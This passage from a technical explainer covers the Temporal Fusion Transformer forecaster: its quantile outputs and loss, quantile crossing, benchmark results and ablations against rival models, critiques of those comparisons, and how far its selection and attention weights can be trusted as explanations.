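The first line adds the attention output to the enriched vector through a gate. The second applies a GRN to each day separately, using the same weights for every day. In Darts, users can replace this GRN with other kinds of feed-forward layer.

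The last line adds the vector $\tilde{\phi}$ from just after the LSTM, which creates a path that bypasses static enrichment, attention and the GRN. If the gate in that line closes, TFT is close to an ordinary LSTM encoder and decoder. The static covariates then affect the forecast only through the variable weights and the LSTM's starting state.

For each future day, TFT computes every quantile as a weighted sum of the final vector:

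$$\hat{y}(q,t,\tau)=W_q\,\tilde{\psi}(t,\tau)+b_q$$

Each quantile has its own row of weights $W_q$ and its own number $b_q$, which together make 161 parameters when the state size is 160. These parameters are the same for every horizon, so if the forecast for day 30 is less certain than the forecast for day 1, the difference has to come from the vectors $\tilde{\psi}$.

This design fixes the maximum horizon, but Darts lets users forecast beyond it. In the library's worked examples, models trained with 12 monthly outputs forecast 24 months. Darts feeds the first year's forecasts back into the model, so TFT forecasts the second year iteratively. The user also has to supply covariate values for that year.

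### Training with the quantile loss

Training needs a measure of error that is smallest, on average, when the forecast equals the quantile. The quantile loss has this property:

$$QL(y,\hat{y},q)=q\,(y-\hat{y})_+ + (1-q)\,(\hat{y}-y)_+$$

The + sign means negative numbers become zero, so only one of the two terms can be positive. Suppose the outcome is 100 and q is 0.9. A forecast of 90 is 10 too low, so its loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A forecast of 110 is 10 too high, so its loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. These losses have the same 9-to-1 ratio as the shop's costs of running short and overstocking.

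The average loss is therefore smallest when the forecast is the 90% quantile, for the same reason that this was the shop's best stock level. For any other q, the average loss is smallest when the outcome has probability q of falling below the forecast. For q = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median.

TFT adds up this loss over all training samples, quantiles and horizons:

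$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{M\,\tau_{max}}\sum_{\text{samples}}\;\sum_{q}\;\sum_{\tau=1}^{\tau_{max}}QL\big(y_{t+\tau},\,\hat{y}(q,t,\tau),\,q\big)$$

M is the number of samples. The formula weights every horizon equally, but forecasts for distant days usually have larger errors and so contribute more to the total. Each grocery sample contributes 90 terms, one for each of three quantiles on each of 30 days.

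Not every implementation outputs quantiles by default. Nixtla's documentation describes a network that predicts several quantiles, but its default loss is the mean absolute error, so it gives one number per day, an estimate of the median. PyTorch Forecasting has seven outputs by default, and Darts has 17 quantiles from 1% to 99%.

### Why can the quantiles cross?

The true 90% quantile is never lower than the median, but TFT does not force its forecasts to follow this order. *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining* (2026) gives the example of a share price with forecasts of 95, 105 and 100 for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. The last two are in the wrong order, an error called quantile crossing.

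In TFT the gap between the two forecasts is

$$\hat{y}(0.9,t,\tau)-\hat{y}(0.5,t,\tau)=(W_{0.9}-W_{0.5})\,\tilde{\psi}(t,\tau)+b_{0.9}-b_{0.5},$$

which is a weighted sum plus a constant, so it can be negative for some vectors. Training pushes the gap towards positive values wherever there are data, because the quantile loss rewards accurate quantiles and accurate quantiles don't cross. With an unusual input, or with too few examples to fit the weights well, the order can fail. The loss scores each quantile separately and has no term for their order.

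The evidence on how often predicted quantiles cross comes from networks other than TFT. *OrderFusion* (2025), which forecasts electricity prices, reports crossing rates of 2.07% for separately trained quantile models and 1.97% for one model with a shared representation. *Forecasting stock return distributions around the globe with quantile neural networks* (2024) reports no crossings from a network trained on all its quantiles jointly. TFT's quantiles share everything except the last layer, which may help keep them in order but evidently doesn't guarantee it. Crossings are more likely with 17 quantiles than with three, because neighbouring quantiles lie closer together.

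The simplest repair is to sort the forecasts. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) argues that sorting discards the learned relations between quantiles. One reason not to worry much about this is that sorting never increases the total quantile loss. If the forecast a for a lower quantile p exceeds the forecast b for a higher quantile q, swapping them reduces the total loss by (q − p)(a − b), whatever the outcome. In the share-price example, swapping 105 and 100 reduces the loss by 0.4 × 5 = 2. However, sorting can't repair a model whose quantiles are in order but badly placed.

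A network's design can also prevent quantiles from crossing. The network in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) predicts the lowest quantile and then the increments between neighbouring quantiles. It makes each increment positive by applying the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$. The same output layer would fit on top of TFT, but the 2019 design doesn't include it.

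### One electricity forecast from start to finish

The electricity data are a convenient example because they have few inputs. The task is to forecast a customer's consumption for each of the next 24 hours from the last 168 hours. The past inputs are consumption, the hour of the day, the day of the week and a time index that counts hours from the start of the data. The last three are also known for the next 24 hours, and the customer's identity is the only static covariate. The table uses a state size of 160, four attention heads and three quantiles, which are the settings used by Lim and colleagues and by MathWorks.

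| Stage | Shape of the array |
|---|---|
| Past inputs | 168 × 4 |
| Future inputs | 24 × 3 |
| Customer's identity | 1 |
| Past inputs as vectors | 168 × 4 × 160 |
| Future inputs as vectors | 24 × 3 × 160 |
| Customer's embedding | 160 |
| Static context vectors | 4 × 160 |
| Past hours after variable selection | 168 × 160 |
| Future hours after variable selection | 24 × 160 |
| Outputs of both LSTMs, joined | 192 × 160 |
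| Gated skip and static enrichment | 192 × 160 |
| Queries and keys, for each head | 192 × 40 |
| Shared values | 192 × 40 |
| Attention weights, averaged over heads | 192 × 192 |
| Weighted averages of the values | 192 × 40 |
| Attention output after $W_H$ | 192 × 160 |
| Gated skip, GRN and final gated skip | 192 × 160 |
| Future hours only | 24 × 160 |
| Quantile forecasts | 24 × 3 |

The network turns 745 input numbers into 72 forecasts. Most of the arrays in between have the same shape because every skip connection adds two arrays, whose shapes must match. The attention layer is fairly small, with 64,000 weights compared with about 205,000 in each LSTM.

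The decoder reaches the ninth forecast hour after nine steps, starting from the encoder's summary of the week. In the attention layer, that hour's four queries can match the keys of 177 hours, namely the 168 past hours and the first nine future ones. The mask sets the weights of the 15 later hours to zero. If training has produced queries that match the same hour on earlier days, the weighted average will consist largely of values from those hours.

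The original design computes attention queries for all 192 hours, including the past ones. PyTorch Forecasting and Darts compute them only for the 24 future hours, which cuts the number of attention weights per head from 36,864 to 4,608. This doesn't change the forecasts, because every layer after attention processes each hour separately and the results for past hours never reach the output.

The 72 numbers are still on the training scale, where each customer's consumption has mean zero and standard deviation one. To convert them to kilowatt-hours, the program multiplies each forecast by that customer's standard deviation and adds the customer's mean. For a customer who averages 200 kWh an hour with a standard deviation of 40 kWh, a median forecast of 0.5 becomes 220 kWh.

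## How well did it forecast in the original experiments, and which parts mattered?

Lim and colleagues tested TFT on four public datasets and reported that it had the lowest error on all four. They chose Electricity and Traffic because earlier papers had used them, Retail for its full mix of inputs, and Volatility because it is a smaller, noisier dataset on which a network might overfit. Electricity and Retail are the consumption and grocery data from the examples above.

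| | Electricity | Traffic | Retail | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | hourly consumption | hourly freeway occupancy, from 0 to 1 | log of daily sales | log of daily volatility |
| Series | 370 | 440 | about 135,000 | 31 or 41 |
| Look-back window | 168 hours | 168 hours | 90 days | 252 trading days |
| Longest horizon | 24 hours | 24 hours | 30 days | 5 trading days |
| Windows for training and validation | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | about 100,000 |
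| Test period | one week, September 2014 | one week, June 2008 | 30 days, around January 2016 | January 2018 to June 2019 |
| Settings tried | 60 | 60 | 60 | 240 |

The Volatility series measure how much a stock index moved within each day, calculated from prices five minutes apart. The paper gives the number of indices as 31 in its text and 41 in its table of settings. Its reported total of about 100,000 windows fits 31 better. Trading days from 2000 to 2017 yield roughly 4,280 windows per index, or about 133,000 for 31 indices and 175,000 for 41. The reported total may be lower than both because some indices have shorter records.

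On all four datasets, Lim and colleagues trained the network on the earliest data, chose settings using a later validation set, and tested on the last period. They drew random combinations of state size, dropout rate, learning rate and three other settings. The values they listed allow 2,646 combinations, so 60 draws cover about 2% of them and 240 draws about 9%. Every model they trained on a given dataset had the same number of draws.

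The best Electricity model took about six hours to train on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017. If all 60 draws had taken that long, the search would have needed 15 days on one processor, though smaller networks would have finished sooner.

### The error measure

The scores are q-Risk, which is the quantile loss added up over the test set and divided by the total size of the targets:

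$$q\text{-Risk}=\frac{2\sum_{\text{samples}}\sum_{\tau=1}^{\tau_{max}}QL\big(y_{t+\tau},\,\hat{y}(q,t,\tau),\,q\big)}{\sum_{\text{samples}}\sum_{\tau=1}^{\tau_{max}}|y_{t+\tau}|}$$

P50 is the version for the median, and P90 is the version for the 90% quantile. The factor of 2 in the formula cancels the 1/2 in the median's loss, so P50 is the total absolute error as a share of the total of the actual values. A P50 of 0.055 on Electricity means the absolute errors add up to 5.5% of all the electricity consumed.

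Large series dominate q-Risk because it sums over all series before dividing. A factory that uses 100 times as much electricity as a household counts about 100 times as much if their percentage errors are equal. The Retail and Volatility targets are logarithms, so a P50 of 0.354 on Retail doesn't mean that forecasts missed unit sales by 35%. The P90 score doesn't show how often the outcome fell below the 90% forecast, which a shop setting its stock by that forecast would want to know.

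### Results against the other models

Each cell below gives P50 and then P90.

| Model | Electricity | Traffic | Retail | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.154 / 0.102 | 0.223 / 0.137 | – | – |
| ETS | 0.102 / 0.077 | 0.236 / 0.148 | – | – |
| TRMF | 0.084 / – | 0.186 / – | – | – |
| DSSM | 0.083 / 0.056 | 0.167 / 0.113 | – | – |
| DeepAR | 0.075 / 0.040 | 0.161 / 0.099 | – | – |
| ConvTrans | 0.059 / 0.034 | 0.122 / 0.081 | 0.429 / 0.192 | 0.047 / 0.024 |
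| Seq2Seq | 0.067 / 0.036 | 0.105 / 0.075 | 0.411 / 0.157 | 0.042 / 0.021 |
| MQRNN | 0.077 / 0.036 | 0.117 / 0.082 | 0.379 / 0.152 | 0.042 / 0.021 |
| TFT | 0.055 / 0.027 | 0.095 / 0.070 | 0.354 / 0.147 | 0.039 / 0.020 |

ARIMA and ETS (exponential smoothing) are classical methods that fit each series separately. TRMF describes many series as mixtures of a few shared patterns, and DSSM uses an LSTM to set the parameters of a simpler statistical model. *Enhancing the Locality and Breaking the Memory Bottleneck of Transformer* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConvTrans, a Transformer with convolutions that pick up local patterns. Seq2Seq is a plain encoder and decoder, and MQRNN is the quantile forecaster of Wen and colleagues.

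On average, TFT's loss was 7% lower than the next best model's for P50 and 9% lower for P90. The P50 margin was about 7% on three datasets and 10% on Traffic. The P90 margin was 21% on Electricity, which raised the average, and between 3% and 7% on the other datasets. For an Electricity customer who averages 200 kWh an hour, moving from ConvTrans to TFT would cut the typical error from 11.8 to 11 kWh, if that customer's percentage errors matched the overall figures.

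Some of the improvement probably comes from forecasting quantiles directly, which Seq2Seq and MQRNN also do. More than 90% of Traffic's occupancy rates lie between 0 and 0.1, and the rest spread up to 1. Lim and colleagues point out that models which assume a bell curve do worse on such data. The three models that forecast quantiles directly have the three lowest P50 scores on Traffic, so the gap between TFT and DeepAR there is weak evidence that attention or variable selection helps.

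### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part contributes, Lim and colleagues ran ablations, in which they replaced one part at a time with something simpler and retrained the network.

| Part | Replacement | Increase in P90 loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM layer | the standard positional encoding of a Transformer | over 6% on average, over 20% on some datasets |
| Attention weights | one trained matrix of weights, the same for every sample | as for the LSTM layer |
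| Static encoders | context vectors set to zero, static inputs copied into every time step | over 2.6% on average, up to 7.9% |
| Variable selection | one trained weight per variable, the same for every sample | as for the static encoders |
| Gates | a linear layer followed by an ELU | 1.9% on average, 4.1% on Volatility |

The paper reports one range for the first two parts together and another for the next two. The largest increase for any part on any dataset was 28.4% for P90 and 23.4% for P50. The parts that carry information across time matter most.

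The one exception was Electricity, where removing the LSTM layer lowered the P50 loss, meaning the forecasts improved. Lim and colleagues suggest that a strong daily cycle dominates electricity use, and that attention can use the same hour on earlier days directly, without much help from neighbouring hours. The LSTM layer was important on the other three datasets. A user with strongly periodic data could reasonably try TFT without it.

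The replacements change the network less than the word "removal" implies. The version without attention weights still averages over past days, but the weights for a given position are the same in every window. Its higher loss shows that adapting the weights to the data helps, but doesn't show how a network with no such averaging would perform. The version without variable selection still gives some variables more weight than others, but can't change those weights from day to day or shop to shop.

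Lim and colleagues take the result for gates on Volatility as evidence that gating suits small and noisy data. The 4.1% difference is weak support, because they report one number per model and did not repeat runs from different random starting weights. In a later test on retail data, described below, the standard deviation of TFT's score over five runs was 3% of the average. The data and error measure were different, but that variation suggests the 1.9% average difference for gates could be mostly chance.

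The ablated networks also kept the settings that had worked best for the full TFT. A network without gates might do better with a different dropout rate or learning rate, so the experiment probably overstates what each part adds. But repeating the random search for five ablated versions on four datasets would have taken 2,100 training runs.

### Was the comparison fair?

The Electricity and Traffic scores each come from a single week. The Electricity week contains 62,160 hourly readings from 370 customers, but they all share the same weather and dates. If one model happened to suit that week, having many customers would do little to correct for it. Retail has a similar weakness because the forecasts for all its series cover the same 30 days. Those days fall roughly in January, but the settings were chosen using December, when people shop differently.

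Lim and colleagues took the test weeks from earlier papers so that they could compare TFT with published scores. The Volatility test runs for 18 months, and TFT's P50 margin there was about as large as on Electricity. A lucky choice of test weeks is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the exact size of the margin on any one dataset is uncertain.

A bigger problem is that Lim and colleagues copied the Electricity and Traffic scores for six of the eight rival models from Li and colleagues instead of running those models themselves. The equal tuning budget therefore applied only to Seq2Seq, MQRNN and TFT on these two datasets, and the other six models may have had different inputs or scaling.

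In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) argue against this practice in general and measure how much such details matter. They trained a plain Transformer with and without calendar inputs on a version of the Electricity data with 321 customers. The mean squared error was 0.136 with them and 0.155 without, a difference of about 6% after taking square roots. That is close to TFT's 7% margin over ConvTrans on Electricity. The experiment shows that a 7% gap between a new score and a copied one is too small to credit to the design of the network, but it did not test TFT and doesn't show that ConvTrans lacked any input.

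The evidence for TFT is stronger on Traffic, Retail and Volatility than on Electricity, the only dataset where its margin over the next best model depends on a copied figure. Lim and colleagues trained the runner-up on Traffic, Seq2Seq, themselves, and they trained every model in the table for Retail and Volatility. Copied figures also tend to come from people who wanted their own model to do well, so they don't obviously understate how well those models perform.

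On Retail and Volatility, Lim and colleagues filled ConvTrans's unknown future inputs with their last available values, which probably made it look worse than it had to. They could instead have dropped those inputs or forecast them with a second model, but the paper reports neither. The filling may account for much of ConvTrans's loss on Retail being 21% higher than TFT's. However, TFT's P50 loss was also about 7% lower than MQRNN's on both datasets, and the filling can't explain that lead because MQRNN doesn't need it.

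### Gradient-boosted trees on Electricity and Traffic

None of the eight comparison models was a gradient-boosted tree model, a leading method in applied forecasting. This method builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Elsayed, Thyssens and colleagues compared such trees with eight recent models on nine datasets in *Do We Really Need Deep Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2021). They put each window of past values in a single row, added the calendar inputs of the last time step, and trained a separate set of trees for each forecast hour.

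The trees did well against most of the neural networks, but not against TFT. The trees' P50 error was 0.067 on Electricity and 0.148 on Traffic, 22% and 56% higher than TFT's 0.055 and 0.095. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that TFT was the only deep model in their study to beat the trees consistently. Their paper is sceptical of deep learning, which makes this good evidence for TFT.

The 2021 comparison isn't an independent check, however, because it copied TFT's scores from the 2019 paper. According to its description, the trees also had a look-back window of only 24 hours, the same length as the horizon, whereas TFT had a week. Without data from the same hour last Monday, the trees are at a disadvantage when they forecast traffic for this Monday. The comparison also lists 963 Traffic series, whereas Lim and colleagues list 440. Even the scores it copied for DeepAR, 0.070 and 0.170, differ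 from the 0.075 and 0.161 in the 2019 table it cites as their source.

### A much lower error on Retail

The most serious early challenge came from Amazon. In *MQTransformer*, Eisenach, Patel and Madeka (2020) added attention to the forecaster of Wen and colleagues. They tested the result on all four datasets with the TFT team's released preprocessing and evaluation code. They also ran MQ-CNN, an existing version of that forecaster that uses convolutions instead of the LSTM. The TFT column repeats the 2019 scores.

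| Dataset | TFT | MQTransformer | MQ-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.055 / 0.027 | 0.057 / 0.027 | 0.076 / 0.035 |
| Traffic | 0.095 / 0.070 | 0.101 / 0.068 | 0.115 / 0.077 |
| Retail | 0.354 / 0.147 | 0.256 / 0.106 | 0.269 / 0.118 |
| Volatility | 0.039 / 0.020 | 0.039 / 0.019 | 0.042 / 0.020 |

TFT and MQTransformer performed almost equally on three datasets. On Retail, MQTransformer's P50 loss was 28% lower than TFT's. Eisenach and colleagues call this a 38% improvement because TFT's loss was 38% higher than MQTransformer's. MQ-CNN, an older design than TFT, also had a far lower loss than TFT on Retail. Retail had the richest inputs of the datasets, so TFT's specialised parts should have helped most there.

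More training data explains little of the gap. Both Amazon models forecast from every day of a series in a single pass, so they could train on all 20 million windows in the Retail training period, while TFT had used 450,000. When Eisenach and colleagues retrained MQTransformer on 450,000 windows, its P50 loss rose only from 0.256 to 0.2645.

The explanation is unclear. MQTransformer encodes holidays with a convolution that looks forwards and backwards in time, so its forecast for a Monday can reflect a holiday the following Friday. TFT's mask prevents this, but no experiment isolates the effect of that difference. MQRNN, a close relative of MQ-CNN, had scored 0.379 in the 2019 tests, and such a large gap between two related models could also come from how each team trained its version.

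Eisenach and colleagues also looked at how forecasts for a given day change as the day approaches. On Retail, TFT's forecasts changed much less than MQTransformer's. Stable forecasts help a supply chain, which has to react to every revision, but the researchers report that TFT failed to use new information as it came in.

They also ran TFT's released code on one V100. The best Retail model took 13 minutes for each pass through its 450,000 windows and reached its lowest validation error on the sixth pass, after about 78 minutes of training. MQTransformer needed five minutes for a pass through all 20 million windows, although part of this difference comes from the software frameworks.

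### Another retail dataset, M5

M5 is a competition to forecast daily sales at Walmart over the next 28 days for 30,490 series. It scores forecasts by a weighted root mean squared scaled error. For each series, this divides the root mean squared error over the 28 days by the typical day-to-day change in past sales. It then averages the results across 12 levels, from single products in single shops up to the whole chain, with more weight on series that earn more revenue.

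In *TSMixer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) trained TFT on these data five times from different random starts. Its average score was 0.670, with a standard deviation of 0.020. The older DeepAR model scored 0.789, so TFT kept its advantage on a new retail dataset, with a score 15% lower. This is better evidence than the original table in one respect, because it includes repeated runs.

However, the paper's own model, TSMixer, outperformed TFT. It has no recurrent layers or attention, and alternates between small networks that combine time steps and small networks that combine variables. The version that accepts static and known future inputs scored 0.640, with a standard deviation of 0.013. Its 4% lead over TFT is larger than either model's spread between runs. Two of TSMixer's authors, Arık and Pfister, had also designed TFT, so they are unlikely to have neglected the older model.

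TSMixer, the winning network, was also much smaller, with 244,000 parameters compared with TFT's 2.9 million. It trained in 3.2 hours, compared with 4 hours for TFT, and produced forecasts about five times as fast. TFT ran in a different software framework, so the speed comparison is only rough.

The same experiments support Lim and colleagues' argument that covariates improve forecasts, since they clearly helped on M5. TSMixer scored 0.737 with past data alone, 0.697 with known future inputs added, 0.657 with static covariates added instead, and 0.640 with both (lower is better). It benefited from the covariates without TFT's elaborate structure.

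Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) note in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* that Chen and colleagues did not include gradient-boosted trees, which the leading M5 entries relied on. Iyer and Dabbeeru's own tuned trees scored 0.551 on the last 28 days of the M5 data they used. This score isn't directly comparable with TFT's 0.670, because the two teams prepared the data and trained their models differently, but it does suggest that beating DeepAR on M5 was a fairly low bar.

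TFT did far worse when Chen and colleagues tested it on popular benchmarks with horizons of 96 to 720 steps and no covariates. On ETTh1, hourly measurements from an electricity transformer, its mean squared error at 96 steps was 0.674. A linear model, which multiplies each past value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, had an error of 0.368. Averaged over the benchmarks, TSMixer's error was 52% lower than TFT's. Chen and colleagues suspect that networks whose weights depend on the data, like TFT, overfit such series, where weighting past values by their position in the window is often enough to make a forecast. TFT's designers intended it for shorter horizons and richer inputs, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform for a shop with planned promotions. For someone with only the past values of a series, they are a good reason to try a linear model first.

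## What do its internal weights explain, and how far can they be trusted?

TFT produces two kinds of weights with every forecast. Selection weights show how the network combines its input variables, and attention weights show how it combines time steps. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents TFT as interpretable. Lim and colleagues propose three uses for the weights: ranking the variables, finding lasting time patterns and detecting unusual periods. They demonstrate each use on their own trained networks but don't check the results against data whose causes are known.

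### Ranking the variables

Lim and colleagues rank the variables by running a trained network on the whole test set and collecting the selection weights. For each variable, they report the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its weights. The table shows the largest medians, and its last column gives the weight each variable would have if all were weighted equally.

| Inputs | Number | Largest median weights | Equal share |
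|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, static | 9 | item number 0.230, shop number 0.161 | 0.111 |
| Retail, past | 11 | log sales 0.324, national holidays 0.138 | 0.091 |
| Retail, future | 8 | national holidays 0.220, promotions 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Electricity, past | 4 | hour of day 0.462, consumption 0.359 | 0.250 |
| Electricity, future | 3 | hour of day 0.738, time index 0.137 | 0.333 |
| Traffic, past | 4 | occupancy 0.473, hour of day 0.296 | 0.250 |
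| Traffic, future | 3 | hour of day 0.781, time index 0.119 | 0.333 |
| Volatility, past | 7 | volatility 0.647, daily return 0.158 | 0.143 |
| Volatility, future | 5 | day of month 0.635, day of week 0.072 | 0.200 |

Most of these rankings look sensible. In the grocery data, past sales matter most among the historical inputs. Holidays and promotions, which affect how much people spend, matter most among the inputs planned for the next month. A ranking that made no sense would be a good reason to check the data for mistakes.

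When adding up the weights of related variables, it helps to compare the total with their equal share. In the grocery data, the median weights of the national, regional and local holiday flags add up to 0.385 among the future inputs. Any three of the eight inputs would total 0.375 if all the weights were equal, so the sum doesn't show that holidays play a large role.

As in the ice cream example, the size of a weight can come largely from layer normalisation. If one of three inputs scores highest and the other two tie, the weights before any learned scaling are 0.81, 0.10 and 0.10, however large the gap. The weights for Traffic's future inputs are 0.78, 0.12 and 0.10, and they barely vary across the test set. They show that the hour of day ranked well above two nearly level inputs, but 0.78 doesn't measure how far above.

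The percentiles show how much a variable's weight varies between samples within one trained network. For past log sales, they run from 0.304 to 0.353. They are not margins of error, because another network, trained on the same data from a different random start, could have a median well outside that range.

The 10th and 90th percentiles are much further apart for some of Volatility's future inputs. For the day of the month, they are 0.069 and 0.913. Lim and colleagues suggest that this input's high median weight may reflect the way markets are known to behave differently around the turn of the month. But the future inputs also include the month and the week of the year, which largely duplicate each other, and the month's weight ranges from 0.008 to 0.713. The network may be switching between calendar inputs for reasons that have little to do with markets.

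### Finding lasting time patterns

The entry α(t, n, τ) of the averaged attention matrix $\tilde{A}$ is the weight given to the day at position n in the window when forecasting horizon τ from day t. Lim and colleagues fix the horizon and the position, collect this weight over all forecast dates and series, and plot its mean and percentiles. If the mean over thousands of forecasts peaks at a particular distance into the past, that suggests a lasting pattern.

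The weights for Electricity and Traffic have clear peaks at daily intervals. Retail has a weaker weekly pattern, and its last few days have the most weight. Volatility has no lasting pattern, and on average its weights are spread evenly over the past 252 trading days. Lim and colleagues compare this to a moving average, which smooths out noise and leaves the trend.

If these plots show attention peaking at the far end of the look-back window, a longer window might help. A strong peak at one lag could also be a reason to add an input, such as sales on the same weekday last week.

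The Retail results also show why selection weights and attention weights need to be read together. The day of the week has a median selection weight of only 0.007 among the past inputs, the lowest of all 11, yet the attention weights follow a weekly pattern. The network may detect the weekly cycle from past sales, or from the day of the week among the future inputs, where its median weight is 0.065. A low selection weight is therefore poor evidence that the forecast ignores the information in that variable.

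### Detecting unusual periods

The third use compares attention on one day with average attention. For a single series with T forecast dates, Lim and colleagues compute

$$\begin{aligned}
\bar{\alpha}(n,\tau) &= \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha(t,n,\tau)\\
\kappa(p,q) &= \sqrt{1-\textstyle\sum_j\sqrt{p_j\,q_j}}\\
\text{dist}(t) &= \frac{1}{\tau_{max}}\sum_{\tau=1}^{\tau_{max}}\kappa\big(\bar{\alpha}(\tau),\,\alpha(t,\tau)\big)
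\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the average pattern for each horizon. The second measures the distance between two lists of weights, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The third averages this distance over the horizons. Suppose the window has four days with average weights of 0.25 each, and today's weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The sum of square roots is about 0.89, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.107}$, or about 0.33.

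Lim and colleagues apply this distance to data from 2001 to 2015 on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and count a value above 0.3 as a significant change of regime. The distance peaks in periods of high volatility, including the 2008 financial crisis. The network spreads its attention evenly in calm periods and concentrates it on sharp changes in the trend in turbulent ones.

This example is interesting but is weak evidence that the method would work as an alarm. It covers one index, and the dates belong to the training period, so the network had already fitted the 2008 crisis. The average pattern also includes dates after the crisis, which a live monitor wouldn't have. The paper doesn't derive the 0.3 threshold. Past volatility is the network's most heavily weighted past input, and a simple rule that flags high volatility would presumably pick out many of the same dates,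 but the paper doesn't compare the method with such a rule.

### What does a selection weight measure?

An input's contribution depends on both its selection weight and the vector that the weight multiplies. In the earlier example with three inputs, past sales had a weight of 0.67 and a processed vector of (2, −2), while the promotion had a weight of 0.24 and a vector of (0.5, 4). In the second entry, sales contribute 0.67 × (−2), or about −1.3, and the promotion contributes 0.24 × 4, or about 1.0. These contributions are similar in size, although the weight for sales is nearly three times the weight for the promotion.

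Layer normalisation limits this problem but doesn't remove it, because each variable has its own learned scaling, so one variable's vectors can still be consistently larger than another's. In the grocery data, the vectors for day of the week would have to be about 46 times as large as those for past sales for the two to contribute equally, which seems unlikely. A factor of two or three seems more plausible, and would be enough to reorder most of the table.

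A variable may also have a large weight but hardly affect the forecast, because its vector is nearly the same every day and so adds a nearly constant amount to the mix. The extreme case of an uninformative weight is the customer's identity in Electricity, for which Lim and colleagues list a weight of 1.000. It is the only static input, so it would have that weight even if it were random numbers.

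The weights also have no sign, so a weight of 0.17 for promotions doesn't show whether promotions raise or lower the forecast, or which days they affect. This can hide a serious fault. TFT's mask stops the forecast for 22 December from using the holiday flag for 25 December, however much weight the flag has.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If two inputs carry the same information, the network can forecast equally well using either one or any mixture of the two. In *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025), a study of river flow, the TFT used precipitation data from three sources, Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS, and generally gave the most weight to Daymet. The study interprets the weights as the relative importance of the sources. The weights may partly reflect data quality, but the model could shift much of Daymet's weight to Maurer if Daymet were missing.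 The combined weight of the three sources is probably more meaningful than how it is divided among them.

### What does an attention weight measure?

Attention works on vectors that have already passed through the LSTM, so the vector for one hour of electricity use also contains information about earlier hours. If the LSTM's forget gate stays at 0.95, about 29% of its memory from 24 hours earlier remains. A peak in attention at yesterday's 9 a.m. shows that the network used the LSTM's state at that hour, which may include much of the information from the day before.

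Information can also reach the forecast through the skip connections around the attention layer. If the gate after attention closes, the attention weights have almost no effect on the forecast, but a plot of them would look just as informative. Anyone using attention to explain a forecast should also check the gates.

In *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021) tested four other attention-based forecasters on synthetic series that followed known rules. Most of them forecast well, but only one, IMV-LSTM, gave reasonably correct explanations on most datasets. In one dataset, each series depended only on its own values 3 and 7 steps earlier, so attention should have peaked at those lags. Instead, one model's attention was concentrated at the start of the ten-step window and IMV-LSTM's at the end.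 The researchers suspect that recurrent layers cause this bias towards the edges.

TFT was not among the four models, but it applies attention to the output of recurrent layers. The heavy weight on the last few days of the grocery window could come from the same bias, from a real effect of recent sales, or from both. The daily peaks in Electricity and Traffic are more convincing, since a bias towards the edges wouldn't produce regular peaks in the middle of the window.

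Barić and colleagues also found that explanations could be wrong because the forecasting problem was too easy. When a series alternated between two values, a network could make near-perfect forecasts from the wrong inputs, which left almost no error for training to correct. IMV-LSTM's explanations improved as these series became chaotic. Real series with strong daily cycles may cause the same problem, because many past days contain nearly the same information.

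### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers were debating whether attention weights explain the predictions of language models before TFT appeared. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in recurrent networks that process text often agreed poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that the existence of other weights doesn't make the trained weights meaningless, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what people want from one.

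Much of the disagreement arises because people mean two different things by a good explanation. Barić and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it gives a justification people can understand, and faithful if higher weights mean a larger effect on the prediction. When the model forecasts electricity use, weights that peak daily are plausible, but whether they are faithful depends on how the network uses them, which knowledge of electricity use can't show.

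Jain and Wallace's point about alternative weights applies to TFT. If the attention layer has nearly the same value vector for the last two Mondays, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the weighted average. The weight on a particular Monday then means little, though the total weight on Mondays could still mean a lot.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed checking whether a network does better with its trained attention weights than with uniform ones. Lim and colleagues ran a similar test by ablating TFT's attention weights, and the result means that the changing weights affect accuracy. This is necessary for a faithful explanation, but it doesn't show that the day with the largest weight had the largest effect.

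A more direct test is to remove the inputs with the largest weights. *CVTA* (2026) does this for a different network, which forecasts irregularly timed series. The researchers set the attention weights of selected variables to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and measured the change in error on the same targets. Masking the most heavily weighted variables made the forecasts substantially and consistently worse, which the researchers take as evidence that the weights are faithful.

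The result applies to that network, but the same test would work on TFT's selection weights. It should include the lowest-weighted variables as a control, as *CVTA* does, because zeroing any weight creates a condition that did not occur in training, which alone could cause some of the increase in error.

### Testing the weights against known causes

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) contains the best direct test of TFT's selection weights. It compares them with SHAP values, which divide the whole difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in many different orders, and records how much each one changes the prediction. An input's SHAP value is the average change it causes across these orders, and can be positive or negative.

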